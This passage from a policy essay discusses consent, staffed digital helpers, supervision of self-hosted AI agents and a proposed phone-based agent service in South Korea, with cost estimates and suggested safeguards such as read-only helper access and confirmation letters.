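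The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that compulsion made the installation prompt useless as a choice because refusing was never practical. Compulsion also made banks' wording unreliable. Of the 17 large banks that Yun and colleagues checked, 13 described installation as required, but two of those let customers log in without the software, so customers who believed the message there installed it unnecessarily.

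A company could easily create the same problem with an agent. If Doreen has to grant access to her email, files and card before the agent will do anything, she will probably grant all three. The company will have her consent on record, but that consent will show only that she wanted a train ticket. The company could largely avoid this by asking for each kind of access when an errand first needs it, as phones now do.

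Researchers could test the claim about habits quite cheaply by showing an unnecessary installation prompt to Koreans who bank on a computer and to similar Koreans who bank only by phone. If both groups refused it equally often, years of compulsory plug-ins probably didn't make people more compliant in general.

### What staffed help costs

Governments can also pay people to help. France set aside €250 million in 2021 for 4,000 digital advisers, who work in places such as libraries and town halls. That comes to about €62,500 per adviser, including training and equipment, for contracts that at first lasted about two years. Singapore recruited 1,000 digital ambassadors in 2020 and aimed to reach 100,000 older people by March 2021, though the ambassadors also helped market stallholders take digital payments.

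An adviser who gave eight one-hour lessons a day, 220 days a year, would give 1,760 lessons a year. At that rate, about 2,800 advisers would need a full year to give one lesson to each of the 5 million users Kakao hopes to have this month. Singapore's planned ratio of 100 older people per ambassador would require 50,000 ambassadors for that many users. Staffed help can't keep up with a campaign that grows that fast, but it doesn't need to reach everyone. If 5% of the users needed help, about the same share as are exempt from Digital Post, about 140 advisers could give each of them a lesson in a year.

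The number of visits doesn't show whether people became independent. Someone who brings the same form to the library every month adds twelve visits a year to the total, which might look like success. A programme could ask people to do the task alone three months later and compare their results with those of people still on the waiting list. Without this comparison, it is hard to know whether advisers teach people or mostly do things for them.

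It may be fine for helpers to do things for some users. A man with dementia won't learn to supervise an agent, however patient his adviser is, and a woman who files one benefit claim in ten years has little reason to learn. Programmes should aim to give such users reliable help with clear limits, rather than independence.

### Who supervises after a free installation?

The engineers at Tencent's event installed OpenClaw and sent people home. Unless those people had arranged their own help, they became the only supervisors of a self-hosted agent they had not been able to install themselves. An installer can lock the settings and turn on automatic updates, but can't answer prompts that appear after the user has gone home.

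Different helpers could fill different parts of this gap.

| Helper | What they do well | Main danger | A useful limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | Knows what the user would want | May steal from the user, or get tired of checking | Own login that can view and stop, but not spend |
| Public adviser | Has training and no sales target | Sees the user only briefly | Acts only while the user is present |
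| Paid installer | Gets the set-up right | May keep the password | Access that ends with the visit |
| Company running the agent | Can watch at all hours and fix a fault for everyone | Earns more if people use the agent more | Pays for its agent's overreach |

The case for helpers is strongest for decisions that stay in effect once made, such as setting a spending cap. A helper may also notice that someone has been paying for a subscription they never wanted. Many people already depend on a relative for their paperwork, so banning helpers would mainly lead them to share passwords again.

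Helpers seem less suited to checking every action. If the nephew looks after four relatives whose agents each send 40 prompts a week, he gets 160 a week. He would develop approval fatigue faster than any of them, and he knows less than Doreen does about when she wants to visit her sister. He should review only the unusual or expensive actions, and Doreen can check details such as the date on her ticket.

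Some relatives who help are themselves a risk, because a person who controls an agent with access to someone's email and money can steal the money and delete the bank's warning. Read-only access prevents most of this, since the helper can see and report a problem but can't move money or delete messages. When a helper needs to spend money, the bank should notify the account holder directly, along with a second person if the account holder has chosen one.

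### An agent reached by phone

SK Telecom's planned phone service for AI for All would remove the need for many of these helpers. People who can't see a screen well, or have never used an app, could ask for a train ticket by talking. Some would gain privacy and independence, because they wouldn't have to wait for a relative to help or tell that relative about an embarrassing medical appointment.

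But she would depend on the agent much as an Indian villager depends on the shopkeeper. She can't see what it has entered and knows only what it tells her. Even a truthful summary of Doreen's train ticket would contain six facts, which is a lot to check by ear.

The company could make this safer by having the agent check the details most likely to be wrong, one at a time, with questions like "Do you also want a ticket home?" After every purchase, it could send a text or printed letter, written by ordinary software from the booking record so that it doesn't repeat the agent's mistake. It should also have a separate phone number, answered by a person who can stop the agent and cancel whatever can still be cancelled. For the first few months, it could restrict the phone service to things that are cheap or easy to undo.

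Nobody has to use AI for All, so Koreans who don't trust it can ignore it. They could lose that choice without any new law if public offices close counters because most people use agents instead. Denmark kept paper letters for those who needed them, and South Korea could likewise guarantee access to a human official.
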